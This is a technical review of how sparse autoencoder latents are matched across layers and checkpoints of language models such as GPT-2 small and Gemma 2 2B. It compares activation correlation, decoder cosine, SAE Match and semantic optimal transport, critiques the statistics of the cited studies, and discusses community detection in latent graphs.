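The choice of matching method can change a conclusion. Suvorikova and colleagues tested whether their autoencoders differed from each other more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference between the two topics was 15 standard errors with weighted transport, 6.9 with a nearest-neighbour score and 1.1 with the Hungarian algorithm. The weighting probably explains most of the gap between transport and the Hungarian algorithm, since transport with equal weights gave only 1.5. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that the methods estimate different quantities, so the largest number does not identify the best method.

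### Latents that have no counterpart

A full one-to-one assignment has to pair every latent, including those with no counterpart. One pair matched by Paulo and Belrose had a similarity of 0.10. Its first latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its second to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Transport has the same problem, because it has to assign all of a latent's weight to latents in the other set.

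The partners of such latents are also unstable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) relies on the fact that small changes in the vectors cannot alter the optimal assignment if a clear enough margin separates distinct features. In the example above, the best total exceeds the other by 0.45, so changing each of the four scores by up to 0.1 would not change the assignment. But a latent with no counterpart may have thousands of candidates with scores near zero, and a slightly different sample of text could give it a different partner.

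Researchers usually discard pairs whose similarity is below a threshold. Paulo and Belrose found that their similarities clustered around a high value and a low one. They counted a latent as shared only if its similarity was at least 0.7 and it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder vectors. Two clusters make it easier to choose a threshold, but not every set of scores has them.

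A threshold should also be higher than the best score that chance would produce among many candidates. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents and the sample has 22,500 tokens, the amount that Lan and colleagues used for most of their Gemma comparisons. Suppose also that every latent fires exactly twice, with equal strength. Two unrelated latents then have about a 1 in 5,600 chance of firing together on one token, which would give them a correlation of 0.5. With 16,384 candidates, each upstream latent should have about three such partners by chance.

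One way to estimate this chance baseline is to shuffle the order of the text passages for only one dictionary, recalculate the scores and apply the same matching rule. Any matches that remain can't be due to the two latents responding to the same text. Shuffling does not rule out latents that match merely because both respond to the same word, so Lan and colleagues' comparison with a partly randomised model is a useful second control.

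In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) built a graph of which latents' firings contain which others'. At each checkpoint, they set the threshold for an edge so that they would expect at most ten edges by chance. To match latents across checkpoints, they instead used a fixed correlation cut-off of 0.5, which is probably high enough to exclude coincidences. They counted a latent as alive only if it fired on at least 100 of 20,000 tokens (0.5%). Two unrelated latents that each fired on 100 tokens would fire together on about half a token on average, whereas a correlation of 0.5 would take about 50 joint firings if the latents were either on or off.

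Without a baseline, a score close to 1 can mean very little. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes using the Hungarian algorithm to match an autoencoder's decoder vectors at successive training checkpoints. The matched cosine was at least 0.984 for every consecutive pair of checkpoints, from initialisation to the end of training. According to the paper, this measure is close to 1 even when the latents' firing patterns are unrelated.

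### Choosing a cut-off of 0.95

Balcells and colleagues wanted a cut-off that would separate latents with equivalent meanings from latents that were merely similar. They used a manual search similar to a binary search, starting at 0.5. At each step, an experimenter read GPT-3.5's descriptions of the latents in random pairs with scores close to the cut-off, judged whether the paired latents seemed equivalent, and tried a higher or lower value accordingly. For Pearson correlation, the search ended at about 0.95.

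A binary search works well if the answers change from "no" to "yes" at a single point on the scale, but the descriptions are too unreliable for that. GPT-3.5 sometimes describes two nearly identical latents differently, as with the word "pad", which would raise the cut-off. Vague descriptions could lower it. For example, one pair with a correlation of only 0.43 has descriptions about credits for sources and citations of news sources, which an experimenter might well accept as equivalent. One wrong answer early in the search can also send it into the wrong half of the range. The 0.95 cut-off is therefore a rough estimate, though it is certainly strict.

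For rare on/off latents, the correlation is about √(sufficiency × necessity), so a correlation threshold of 0.95 requires a product of at least 0.9025. If the two latents fire equally often, each must fire on at least 95% of the other's tokens. If one latent fires only where the other does, it must fire at least 90% as often as the other.

| Cut-off | Sufficiency × necessity | Overlap needed if both fire equally often | Firings needed by a latent inside a broader one |
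|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 50% | 25% of the broader latent's |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 70% | 49% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 95% | 90% |

A cut-off of 0.95 excludes almost every case in which one latent splits into several. If a latent splits into two equal parts, each part has a correlation of about 0.71 with the original, which passes a cut-off of 0.7 but not one of 0.95. If it splits into five equal parts, each correlation is about 0.45, which is too low even for a cut-off of 0.5.

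When firing strength varies, the requirement applies mainly to strong firings. Suppose an upstream latent fires at strength 10 on 1,000 tokens and at strength 1 on another 1,000, and the downstream latent fires only on the first 1,000, also at strength 10. If any positive activation counts as a firing, sufficiency is 0.5, but Pearson correlation is about 0.995.

A high cut-off also makes the choice of rule less important. If an upstream latent has a correlation of at least 0.95 with each of two downstream latents, those two must correlate at 0.80 or more with each other, so they are near-duplicates. At a cut-off of 0.7, the two need not be correlated at all, so a threshold alone can give a latent several quite different partners. In Balcells and colleagues' data, a substantial number of latents had more than ten downstream partners only when the cut-off was 0.2 or lower.

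### Chaining matches over several layers

Researchers often follow a latent through a model by chaining matches from layer to layer. In the "panic" chain, the correlations between matched latents in adjacent layers, from layer 0 to layer 6, are 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.96, but none of these is the correlation between the first latent and the last.

If the mismatches at different steps are unrelated to each other, the correlation between the two ends should be about the product of the six scores, or 0.89. But it could be as low as 0.40 if every step moves the firing pattern in the same direction. A Pearson correlation is the cosine of the angle between two firing patterns after subtracting their averages, and in this worst case the six angles add up to about 66 degrees. Real chains are unlikely to be that bad, but we can't rule it out from the step scores alone.

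If every link has a correlation of exactly 0.95, the product of the correlations is 0.57 after the 11 steps needed to cross the 12 GPT-2 small dictionaries. The guaranteed minimum correlation between the first and last latents falls to zero after five steps, or fewer at lower cut-offs. Suppose the first latent fires on tokens 1 to 1,000 in a large sample, the second on tokens 501 to 1,500 and the third on tokens 1,001 to 2,000. Both links have a correlation of about 0.5, yet the first and third latents never fire together.

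Wrong matches accumulate too. If each match has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of 11 matches has only about an 80% chance of containing no mistakes. A single wrong match can attach the rest of the chain to the wrong latent. Raising the cut-off makes wrong matches rarer, but it also breaks more chains that should have continued.

The simplest check is to correlate the two ends of the chain directly, which takes one extra score per chain. Stecher and colleagues did this for chains of latents across training checkpoints. They correlated the long-lived latents' early firing patterns with their final ones and report that the correlation was already high at step 1,000 of 143,000.

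Comparing non-adjacent layers directly can also help when a chain of matches breaks. If a latent at layer 2 has no match at layer 3 but has a correlation of 0.97 with one at layer 4, the layer 3 dictionary may have failed to learn a latent for that feature.

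## Matching by decoder weights, and where it disagrees with activations

Comparing decoder vectors takes much less compute than correlating activations, because it needs no text and only a single matrix multiplication for two dictionaries. Within one layer, the two methods seem to mostly agree on close matches. Across layers, comparing decoder vectors is less reliable, because two latents can match in the tokens they fire on but not in the direction they write, or vice versa.

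### Cosine similarity between decoder vectors

If d is a decoder vector from the upstream dictionary and e is one from the downstream dictionary, their cosine similarity is

cos(d, e) = d · e / (‖d‖ ‖e‖)

The cosine similarity between two decoder vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Laptev and colleagues match each latent to its nearest neighbour by this measure and link the pairs into flow graphs.

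The dot product multiplies corresponding entries of d and e, so it only makes sense if each entry plays the same role in both vectors. Two dictionaries for the same layer meet this condition automatically. For two layers of the residual stream, it depends on what the blocks in between do. A "panic" direction may stay the same from layer 2 to layer 3, but a block could also read it and write the same information along a new direction, and the cosine would then fail to match the two latents.

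A cosine can be well above chance and still not indicate a match. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, and the best of 768 random candidates would reach about 0.11. Bussmann and Leask took a latent that fires on "make sure" and looked for its nearest neighbours in a dictionary of 768 latents for the same layer. The closest, with a cosine of 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "note". Of the next two, both at 0.30, one responds to "surely" and "no doubt" and the other to "protect" and "security". These meanings are loosely related, but none of the three latents is a counterpart. Bussmann and Leask used a cut-off of 0.7, which they call somewhat arbitrary. It is close to the cosine of 45 degrees, the angle halfway between aligned and perpendicular.

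### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, a method for pairing the latents of two layers from their weights alone. It treats the downstream dictionary as roughly a shuffled copy of the upstream one, and looks for the one-to-one pairing π with the smallest total squared distance:

minimise Σ_i ‖d_i − e_π(i)‖²

Each term expands to ‖d_i‖² + ‖e_π(i)‖² − 2 d_i · e_π(i). Every latent appears in exactly one pair, so the squared lengths add up to the same total under any pairing, and only the dot products depend on the pairing. If the decoder vectors have length one, SAE Match is therefore the optimal one-to-one assignment described earlier, with cosines in place of correlations. It shares that method's weakness of pairing latents that have no counterpart.

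Balagansky and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, which use JumpReLU and so have a threshold θ_i for each latent. They noticed that the average threshold follows the growth in the length of the stream's vectors from layer to layer. Decoder vectors of length one don't reflect this growth, so Balagansky and colleagues moved it into the weights, a step they call folding:

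1. Divide each latent's encoder vector and encoder bias by θ_i.
2. Multiply its decoder vector by θ_i.
3. Set its threshold to 1.

Folding leaves the autoencoder's output unchanged. For example, a latent with a threshold of 5, an activation of 20 and a decoder vector d contributes 20d to the reconstruction. After folding, its activation is 4 and its decoder vector is 5d, so it still contributes 20d.

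With folded decoder vectors, the best pairing is the one that maximises

Σ_i θ_i φ_π(i) cos(d_i, e_π(i))

where φ is the downstream latent's threshold. It follows that growth in the stream can't change the decoder part of the matching if it affects all latents equally. If every downstream threshold doubled, the total for every pairing would double too, and the best pairing would still be the best. Folding matters only through differences between latents in the same dictionary. It gives more weight to latents with high thresholds and tends to pair them with each other.

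The evidence on folding is mixed. Balagansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that it improved their matches, as measured by a language model's ratings of whether paired latents had the same meaning and by how often paired latents fired together. In 2025, Laptev and colleagues tested it on layers 14 and 15 and found that it had almost no effect on the pairing, except when the matching also used the encoder biases. These results may be compatible, because the 2024 experiments matched on encoder vectors and biases as well as decoder vectors, and folding changes how much each of these contributes to the match. Laptev and colleagues also found that matching each latent to the one with the highest cosine similarity predicted the next layer's activations better than a one-to-one pairing did.

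### Why encoder vectors match poorly

For layers 19 and 20, Balagansky and colleagues matched latents by encoder vectors, decoder vectors and both. Decoder vectors alone did about as well as both, while encoder vectors alone did badly. They left the reasons to future work, but Bussmann and Leask pass on a likely explanation from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda: a decoder vector only has to point along the feature's direction, while an encoder vector has to detect the feature without responding to others whose directions overlap with it.

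Suppose one feature has direction a and a second has direction b, 60 degrees away. An encoder vector that responds to the first but not the second must be perpendicular to b, which turns it 30 degrees away from a. If the second feature is absent at the next layer, the encoder vector there can point along a. The first feature's decoder vectors at the two layers then have a cosine of 1, but its encoder vectors have a cosine of only 0.87. In a real model, many features interfere with each other, and the set of interfering features changes from layer to layer.

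### Failure in the early layers

Balagansky and colleagues judged their matches by asking GPT-4o mini whether the paired latents' automatic descriptions, taken from the public website Neuronpedia, meant the same thing. Almost no pairs in the first layers of Gemma 2 2B received the top rating. That share began to rise only after layer 10 of 26, and from there matches stayed recognisable for about five layers. The share of paired latents that fired together followed a similar curve but never fell to zero.

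Their main explanation is uneven sparsity. The dictionaries for layers 0 to 5 had L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68. A one-to-one pairing can't work well between layers 2 and 3. On an average token, 141 latents are active at layer 2 but only 59 at layer 3, so at least 82 of the 141 must be paired with inactive latents. When Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more similar L0 values, the matches predicted the next layer's activations better.

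Uneven sparsity is unlikely to be the only cause, though. L0 only ranged from 68 to 77 across layers 5 to 10, yet the ratings were still poor there. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare. That would explain why the ratings fell further than the rate of joint firing.

The level of sparsity seems to matter as well as its evenness. Balagansky and colleagues tried five levels in a separate experiment on layers 20 and 21, and the matches predicted the next layer best at an L0 of about 70. They suspect that when more than 100 latents are active per token, many are noisy and hard to match.

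### Replacing a layer with permuted latents

If matched latents really are interchangeable, it should be possible to skip a layer by relabelling them. Balagansky and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Encode the residual stream at layer t with that layer's own autoencoder.
2. Give each activation to the matched latent in the dictionary for layer t+1.
3. Decode with the decoder for layer t+1, and run the rest of the model on the result.

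The test used 100 passages each of web text, Wikipedia text and computer code. Skipping a layer this way from layer 10 onwards made the model's predictions only slightly worse, apart from a larger drop on code at the last layer. Skipping an earlier layer made the predictions worse than skipping a later one.

However, the matching may contribute little to this result. As a baseline, Balagansky and colleagues also skipped the layer without matching, decoding with layer t's own decoder vectors. The permuted version did worse than this baseline in early layers and only equalled it in later ones. In the experiment with five sparsity levels, it still raised the model's loss more than the baseline did. So the test shows that a single late layer changes the stream only slightly, and that the matched vectors are close enough to stand in for the originals. It doesn't show that they describe the next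 layer any better than layer t's vectors do.

In another version, only the pairs with the smallest squared distances switched to the new decoder vectors. This generally predicted the next layer better than switching every pair. Balagansky and colleagues take this as evidence that a small distance reflects similar meaning. But switching fewer latents would also improve the prediction if each switch did a little harm.

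### When the two scores disagree

Decoder cosine and activation correlation can each be high or low, which gives four cases:

| | High decoder cosine | Low decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| High activation correlation | The same feature continues in the same direction | The feature's direction has changed, or two different features always occur together |
| Low activation correlation | A latent has split but kept its direction, the dictionaries differ in sparsity, or the text is too limited | There is no counterpart, or several latents share its role |

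When both scores are high, the pair is a good candidate for the same feature. For example, Bussmann and Leask found two latents with a cosine of 0.99 in dictionaries of different widths, both of which fire strongly on the word "with". The scores must be very high for the latents to be interchangeable. By Li's formula, two equally strong latents in the same layer with a cosine and a firing similarity of 0.9 each have a relative squared difference of 0.38, above the 0.25 he allowed.

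Two latents can have a high activation correlation and a low decoder cosine even if the original direction remains. Suppose the MLP block at layer 3 responds to the "panic" direction d by adding a perpendicular vector w, perhaps carrying information about emergencies. Since d and w now always occur together, the layer 3 dictionary can represent both with one latent whose decoder vector lies along d + w. The cosine between the old and new decoder vectors is 0.71 if w is as long as d, and 0.45 if w is twice as long. The firing pattern is the same in both cases. A true rotation would also require a block to cancel d, so one could distinguish the two by checking whether the residual stream at layer 3 still has a large component along d on "panic" tokens. Something similar can happen during training, where a latent's firing pattern may stabilize before its direction does.

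Two different features can also produce the same combination of scores. In a small corpus, "panic" might be the only word that begins with "pan". A latent for the spelling and a latent for the meaning would then fire on the same tokens, though their decoder directions differ. A larger corpus that also contained "pan" and "panda" would separate them.

Splitting can produce a low correlation with a high cosine. If a money latent splits into ten equally common currency latents that all keep its direction, each has a cosine of 1 with the original but a correlation of 0.32. Balcells and colleagues give a possible example from GPT-2 small, in which a latent at layer 2 fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and one at layer 4 fires only on evidence in court. A correlation cut-off of 0.95 would discard such a pair. A decoder comparison might keep it if the two directions are similar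 enough. Necessity would also reveal the relationship, whatever the directions are.

A high cosine with a low correlation can also have more mundane causes. The two latents may have different thresholds, or one dictionary may have a much lower L0 than the other. One of the latents may be dead, or may fire so rarely that the sample contains only a few of its activations. If the dictionaries started from the same seed and training barely changed a latent in either one, the two decoder vectors could still resemble each other because they began as the same random vector.

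When both scores are low, the feature may still be present in the other dictionary, split across several latents. If a latent's decoder vector is an equal mixture of ten perpendicular decoder vectors in the other dictionary, its cosine with each is only 0.32. Comparing latents one pair at a time will not find this relationship, whichever score is used. Predicting the latent from a weighted sum of several others, as Li, Yosinski and colleagues did for image networks, might reveal it.

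Balcells and colleagues suggested that combining statistical and geometric scores might improve on either alone. Within a layer, Li's formula gives a principled reason to multiply them, since the similarity of two equally strong contributions depends on the product of the two scores. The product is useful for deciding whether two latents are interchangeable, but it doesn't show why they aren't. A correlation of 0.95 with a cosine of 0.4 suggests a changed direction, while a correlation of 0.4 with a cosine of 0.95 suggests a split, yet both give the same product.

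### How often the scores agree

In 2024, Bussmann and Leask compared dictionaries of different widths for the same layer and found that decoder cosine similarity correlated highly with a measure of how much two latents' activations overlap. They claimed this only for similar latents, so it doesn't cover pairs with middling scores. Balcells and colleagues provide some indirect support. They grouped latents using activation scores alone, and in the three example groups they illustrate, latents from the same layer had decoder cosine similarities of at least 0.75.

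Laptev and colleagues ran the most direct test across layers. They took 250 passages from each of four datasets (web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code) and picked five random tokens from each passage. For each residual-stream latent active on those tokens, they found the latent with the highest cosine similarity in each of three other dictionaries: the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and its attention output. They then checked which of these three matches were active on the same token and sorted the residual-stream latents into eight groups, one for each combination.

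Laptev and colleagues broadly found that latents that fire together with their MLP partner have higher MLP cosines than latents that don't, and they conclude that similarity of direction is a good proxy for activation correlation. They saw the same general pattern in a Llama model, although the groups were slightly harder to tell apart.

This conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Laptev and colleagues counted how often two groups' cosines differed at a significance level of 0.001. One comparison was between latents whose MLP partner alone fired and latents whose MLP and attention partners both fired. These groups differ only in whether the attention partner fired, and their attention cosines differed significantly in every test, as predicted. But their MLP cosines also differed in 72% of tests and their residual-stream cosines in 67%. With samples this large, small differences are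 enough to reach significance, so the test shows that a relationship exists but not that it is strong. Joint firing on a token is also a looser standard than a high correlation over a whole corpus.

The most common group in Gemma was latents with none of their three partners firing. Some of these latents presumably had low cosine similarity to their partners. Laptev and colleagues mention sporadic activations and matching errors as possible explanations. They also found that the same latent could fall into different groups on different tokens, so it may fire with its nearest neighbour in some contexts and without it in others.

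In GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found decoder cosine across layers less useful on its own than their activation scores. They pointed out that comparing weights ignores the data that passes through the model. They published no figures for this early attempt, so it is hard to know how badly the cosine did.

These findings can all be true because they address different questions. Bussmann and Leask compared close pairs in a single layer, where the coordinates are identical. Laptev and colleagues showed that cosines are higher on average when latents fire together, but many individual pairs could still be mismatched. Balcells and colleagues wanted to link individual latents across layers, where those mismatches matter most. The dictionaries also differed, and the shared seed of the Gemma Scope autoencoders may have brought the directions in neighbouring layers closer.

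The disagreement about depth is more puzzling. Weight matching in Gemma 2 2B worked badly in early layers and better in later ones, whereas Balcells and colleagues found fewer close activation matches in the later layers of GPT-2 small. Both the model and the method differ, so we can't tell which is responsible without computing both scores on the same dictionaries.

### Semantic optimal transport

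Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, argue that decoder vectors from different layers are not properly comparable, and that a single vector leaves out the contexts in which a latent fires. They represent a latent by its strongest contexts instead:

1. Find the 500 tokens on which the latent fires most strongly. Give each a weight proportional to the activation, so that the weights add up to 1.
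2. Represent each token by the model's own activation vector at one chosen layer. For cross-layer matching, this is the layer of the latent that needs a partner, and both latents use it.
3. Find the cheapest way to move the first latent's weights onto the second latent's contexts, where the cost of moving one unit of weight is the distance between the two activation vectors.

If z_p is the vector for the first latent's context p, and z_q is the vector for the second latent's context q, the distance between the latents is

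D = min Σ π_pq ‖z_p − z_q‖

where π_pq is the weight moved from p to q. The best match is the latent with the smallest D. This is a different use of transport from that of Suvorikova and colleagues, who moved weight between the latents of two dictionaries. Here the weight moves between the contexts of two individual latents.

The second step removes the need for shared coordinates. A token passes through every layer, so a latent from layer 12 also has contexts at layer 25. Multiplying all of a latent's activations by a constant doesn't change the distance, because the weights are relative.

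Two latents can have a small D without firing on the same tokens. Suppose activation vectors are points on a line. Latent u has half its weight at 0 and half at 1, and latent v has half at 0.1 and half at 1.1. They share no tokens, so their correlation is about zero, but D is 0.1 because each half only has to move 0.1. A third latent, w, with all its weight at 0.5, has the same average position as u, but every part of u's weight has to move 0.5 to reach it. Transport therefore matches u with v, while a comparison of averages would match u with w.

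This could help with latents that share a theme but fire most strongly on different examples of it. Wang and colleagues suspected that such latents lower correlations between models. But it also means that two latents can be a small distance apart without firing together. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday", for example, may have very similar contexts but never fire on the same token. If one dictionary has no "Monday" latent, transport may match the other dictionary's "Monday" latent to its "Tuesday" latent, even though a correlation near zero would be evidence against that match.

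### Results for adjacent and distant layers

Cao and colleagues tested the method on residual-stream dictionaries they trained for GPT-2 and on Gemma Scope dictionaries for MLP outputs. For each pair of layers, they sampled 100 latents and used every method to find a partner for each one. A language model wrote a caption for each latent from the text that activated it, then judged whether the captions in each pair were similar. The table gives the percentage of pairs it judged similar.

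| Layers compared | Semantic optimal transport | Decoder cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

In GPT-2, transport has only a small lead over cosine. Cao and colleagues report a margin of error of about ±2 percentage points for adjacent layers, but this covers only the judge's inconsistency over five runs. With 100 latents, the sampling error of a percentage near 68 is almost five points. When they later reran transport on the same latents with the same settings, it scored 72.2% instead of 68.2%, a change twice as large as its original lead over cosine. The two methods are therefore about equally good for adjacent layers of GPT-2's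 residual stream. This makes it less likely that GPT-2's geometry caused the unpromising early results of Balcells and colleagues, who worked at the same position in the model.

The large lead in Gemma has a simpler explanation than the one Cao and colleagues emphasise. Their Gemma dictionaries describe what each MLP block adds to the residual stream, not the stream itself. These outputs share coordinates because they are all added to the same stream, but information written by one block remains available, so the next block doesn't have to write it again in the same direction. Decoder cosine should therefore do badly here, and the result is weak evidence of how it would do on Gemma's residual stream.

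SAE Match may also have been at a disadvantage. GPT-2's TopK dictionaries have no thresholds, so Cao and colleagues scaled each decoder vector by the latent's smallest positive activation. They then seem to have picked the nearest vector for each latent, whereas the original method finds the best overall pairing. Vector lengths cancel out when comparing overall pairings, but they affect which vector is nearest, so the nearest vector can point in an unrelated direction. For example, a vector of length 1 has a squared distance of 1.4 from a vector of length 2 at a cosine of 0.9, but only 1.25 from a perpendicular vector of length 0.5.

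Cao and colleagues also tried matching distant layers by chaining matches through all the layers in between. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, chaining cut the share of similar pairs from 20.0% to 7.8% for cosine and from 22.2% to 6.8% for SAE Match. In this test, the errors that built up along the chain did more harm than the distance between the layers. Laptev and colleagues had recommended chaining because they expected distant layers to be difficult to compare directly.

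### How much the transport step adds

Most of the improvement in Gemma seems to come from putting both latents' contexts in the same layer. Cao and colleagues tested a version that averages each latent's contexts into a single point and compares the points. For Gemma layers 12 and 13, it scored 55.2%, compared with 58.6% for transport and 20.4% for decoder cosine. It scored higher than transport for Gemma layers 12 and 25 (39.6% against 33.6%) and for GPT-2 layers 0 and 11 (19.6% against 17.2%).

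The method also doesn't need all 500 contexts. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the score was 37.6% with one context per latent and 61.0% with 16, about as good as with 500. Only the score for layers 12 and 25 clearly improved with more than 16, rising from 29.2% to 38.6% with 256.

The choice of judge favours transport over methods that use weights, because the captions summarise the text on which each latent fires most strongly, which is also what transport compares. Cao and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on captions. They replaced latents with their partners and checked how well the result reproduced the layer's activations, but this barely distinguishes the methods. In adjacent layers of GPT-2, transport explained 98.66% of the variance and a gradient-based method explained 98.63%, although the judge accepted only 8.6% of the gradient-based method's matches.

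Cao and colleagues also ran a test within a single layer of Gemma, using latents that fire on sums such as "3 + 4 =". For each latent, every method picked the most similar other latent in the same dictionary. Ten volunteers, who didn't know which method had made each choice, compared the patterns of sums on which the latents fired and clearly preferred the matches from transport. The latents already shared coordinates, so decoder cosine's weaker matches evidently had another cause. This result is consistent with the agreement Bussmann and Leask found for close pairs, because a latent's nearest neighbour in its own dictionary is often only a partial match, and similarity in direction is most likely to differ from similarity in firing when the match is partial.

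None of these experiments includes activation correlation as a baseline. They show that comparing contexts can work better than comparing weights, but not whether transport improves on correlating activations over the same text.

### Cost and data

| | Decoder weights | Activation correlation | Semantic optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 10 million tokens in Balcells and colleagues' study | 128,000 tokens for GPT-2, 1.28 million for Gemma |
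| Coordinates | Both dictionaries must share them | No shared coordinates needed | Both latents' contexts must have vectors in one common space |
| Rare latents | Included, even if dead | Unreliable with few joint firings | Tested only on latents with at least 30 firings |

Decoder cosine and activation correlation are both computed by multiplying two matrices. For two GPT-2 dictionaries of 24,576 latents, the matrices have 768 numbers per latent for cosine and 10 million for correlation over 10 million tokens, so correlation takes about 13,000 times as many multiplications. Almost all of the activations are zero, so a program that skips the zeros can avoid nearly all of these multiplications. It still has to run the language model and both autoencoders over the text.

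Transport needs less text but more computation per pair of latents. To limit this, Cao and colleagues compare each latent's average context with every candidate's and solve the transport problem only for the 25 closest. Matching a whole dictionary of 16,384 latents this way would still require solving about 410,000 transport problems, each with up to 250,000 pairs of contexts. The smaller text sample also excludes latents that fire rarely, because a latent must fire about once every 4,300 tokens to reach the minimum of 30 firings in 128,000 tokens.

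An alternative that takes less compute is to shortlist candidates by decoder cosine and compute correlations only for those. With 50 candidates per latent, the 604 million sums of products for a pair of GPT-2 dictionaries would shrink to about 1.2 million. But if a latent's counterpart has changed direction, the shortlist may omit it, and the latent would then wrongly appear to have no match.

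## Graphs that follow latents through the layers

Matching latents between every pair of neighbouring layers produces a graph that runs from the first layer to the last. Balcells and colleagues built such a graph for GPT-2 small in 2024 from activation statistics, and Laptev and colleagues built graphs for Gemma 2 2B in 2025 from decoder cosines. Both groups then removed upstream latents to see what happened downstream. Removing a latent tended to have a larger effect when the match was closer, but an edge alone doesn't show that one latent causes another to fire.

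### From scores to a graph

The GPT-2 graph has 294,912 nodes, one for each of the 24,576 latents in each of 12 layers. Edges only run between neighbouring layers. Balcells and colleagues built and displayed it as follows:

1. Choose one of the four measures, such as Pearson correlation or necessity, and score every pair of latents in neighbouring layers. Each measure gives a different graph.
2. Drop every score below 0.1, which removes most of the possible edges.
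3. Run a community detection algorithm on what remains, to find groups of closely connected latents.
4. For a drawing, keep only the latents that fire on the last token of a chosen prompt, or only those in one community, and show the edges above a chosen score.

The prompt determines the nodes but not the edges, which come from activation correlations over 10 million tokens of text. An edge therefore means that two latents tend to fire together in general and that both fire on this prompt. The model may not have used that connection here.

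### How the algorithms find communities

Balcells and colleagues used two standard algorithms, Louvain and Leiden. Both can search for the grouping with the highest modularity, which compares the edges inside each community with the number that chance would produce:

Q = Σ_c [ L_c / m − (K_c / 2m)² ]

Here m is the number of edges in the graph, L_c is the number inside community c, and K_c is the sum of the degrees of the community's nodes, where a node's degree is its number of edges. The second term is the share of edges expected inside the community if the graph were rewired at random with every node's degree unchanged. A weighted version replaces these counts with sums of similarity scores.

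Louvain starts with every latent in its own community and moves latents into neighbouring communities whenever that raises Q. It then treats each community as a single node and repeats the process. Louvain can return a community whose parts aren't connected to each other, and Leiden adds a step that prevents this.

The simplest communities are chains with one latent per layer, like the "panic" chain, whose members share many of their strongest tokens. Other communities branch. In one, a latent at layer 5 fires on "special" in several contexts, and a latent at layer 7 fires on "Special" only in the titles of law enforcement officials. The "evidence" latent at layer 2 similarly leads to latents in later layers that detect the word in mutually exclusive contexts.

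Both branches came from the necessity graph, which suits them for the same reason that necessity picked out the money and dollar latents. According to the group's summary, *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, they found the "evidence" branch by looking for the previous-layer latent that fired most often alongside the later one. A latent that fires almost everywhere would also pass that test, so a branch is convincing only if the upstream latent is reasonably rare.

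Some communities mix unrelated topics. Louvain put latents for the name "allen" and latents for the name "adams" into one community of the Pearson graph. This may reflect how modularity works more than how GPT-2 represents names. If e edges connect two communities, merging them changes Q by

(1/m) × (e − K_1 K_2 / 2m)

Suppose each name has a chain of 12 latents, and one stray edge connects the chains. Each chain has 11 internal edges, so K is 23 for each, and K_1 K_2 is 529. Merging the chains raises Q if the whole graph has at least 265 edges, and a graph of almost 300,000 latents has far more. The stray edge requires a correlation of only 0.1, which two equally common on/off latents reach by sharing a tenth of their firings. A higher cut-off would remove many such edges, but it would also disconnect specific latents from general ones.

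Modularity also ignores the layers. A latent at layer 5 can only have edges to latents in layers 4 and 6, but modularity's random baseline spreads that latent's expected edges over all 12 layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest using an algorithm designed for layered graphs, or penalising communities that contain many latents from the same layer.

The forum post *Preliminary results on building graphs from SAEs* describes a similar problem. Groups with no edges to the rest of the graph had clear themes, such as "has been" followed by particular words. The communities that an algorithm found in the large connected part had less clear themes, and many contained a latent that didn't fit. A community is therefore a useful list of latents to read through, but the grouping isn't evidence that the model uses those latents as a unit.

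### Do two upstream latents form an AND or an OR?

Balcells and colleagues also looked for downstream latents with exactly two upstream neighbours whose necessity or sufficiency was at least 0.999. They interpreted high necessity as an approximate AND and high sufficiency as an approximate OR, but each interpretation needs one more statistic to support it.

In their Estonia example, the downstream latent fires on mentions of Estonia. One upstream latent is labeled as places in the Baltic region, and the other as place names, especially Estonian ones, and people connected with legal matters. Each has a necessity of 0.999, so the Estonia latent fires almost only where both upstream latents fire, and at most 0.2% of its firings can lack at least one of them.

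An AND also requires the converse, that the Estonia latent fires wherever both upstream latents do. Suppose the Baltic latent fires on 5,000 tokens, the place-name latent on 3,000, and both together on 1,000. If the Estonia latent fires on 400 of those 1,000 tokens, both necessities are 1, but it stays silent on the other 600, which might be mentions of Latvia. The missing statistic is the joint sufficiency:

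joint sufficiency = tokens where all three fire / tokens where both upstream latents fire

In this example it is 0.4, so the AND reading fails. It would hold if the joint sufficiency were close to 1.

High sufficiency leaves the opposite gap. In the "Life" example, two latents at layer 0 each have a sufficiency of at least 0.999 with a latent at layer 1 that fires on the term "Life". GPT-3.5 described one upstream latent as organisations with "Life" in their name, and the other as terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". The layer 1 latent fires almost wherever either of them does, but it might also fire in many other places. To rule that out, one needs the joint necessity:

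joint necessity = tokens where the downstream latent and at least one upstream latent fire / tokens where the downstream latent fires

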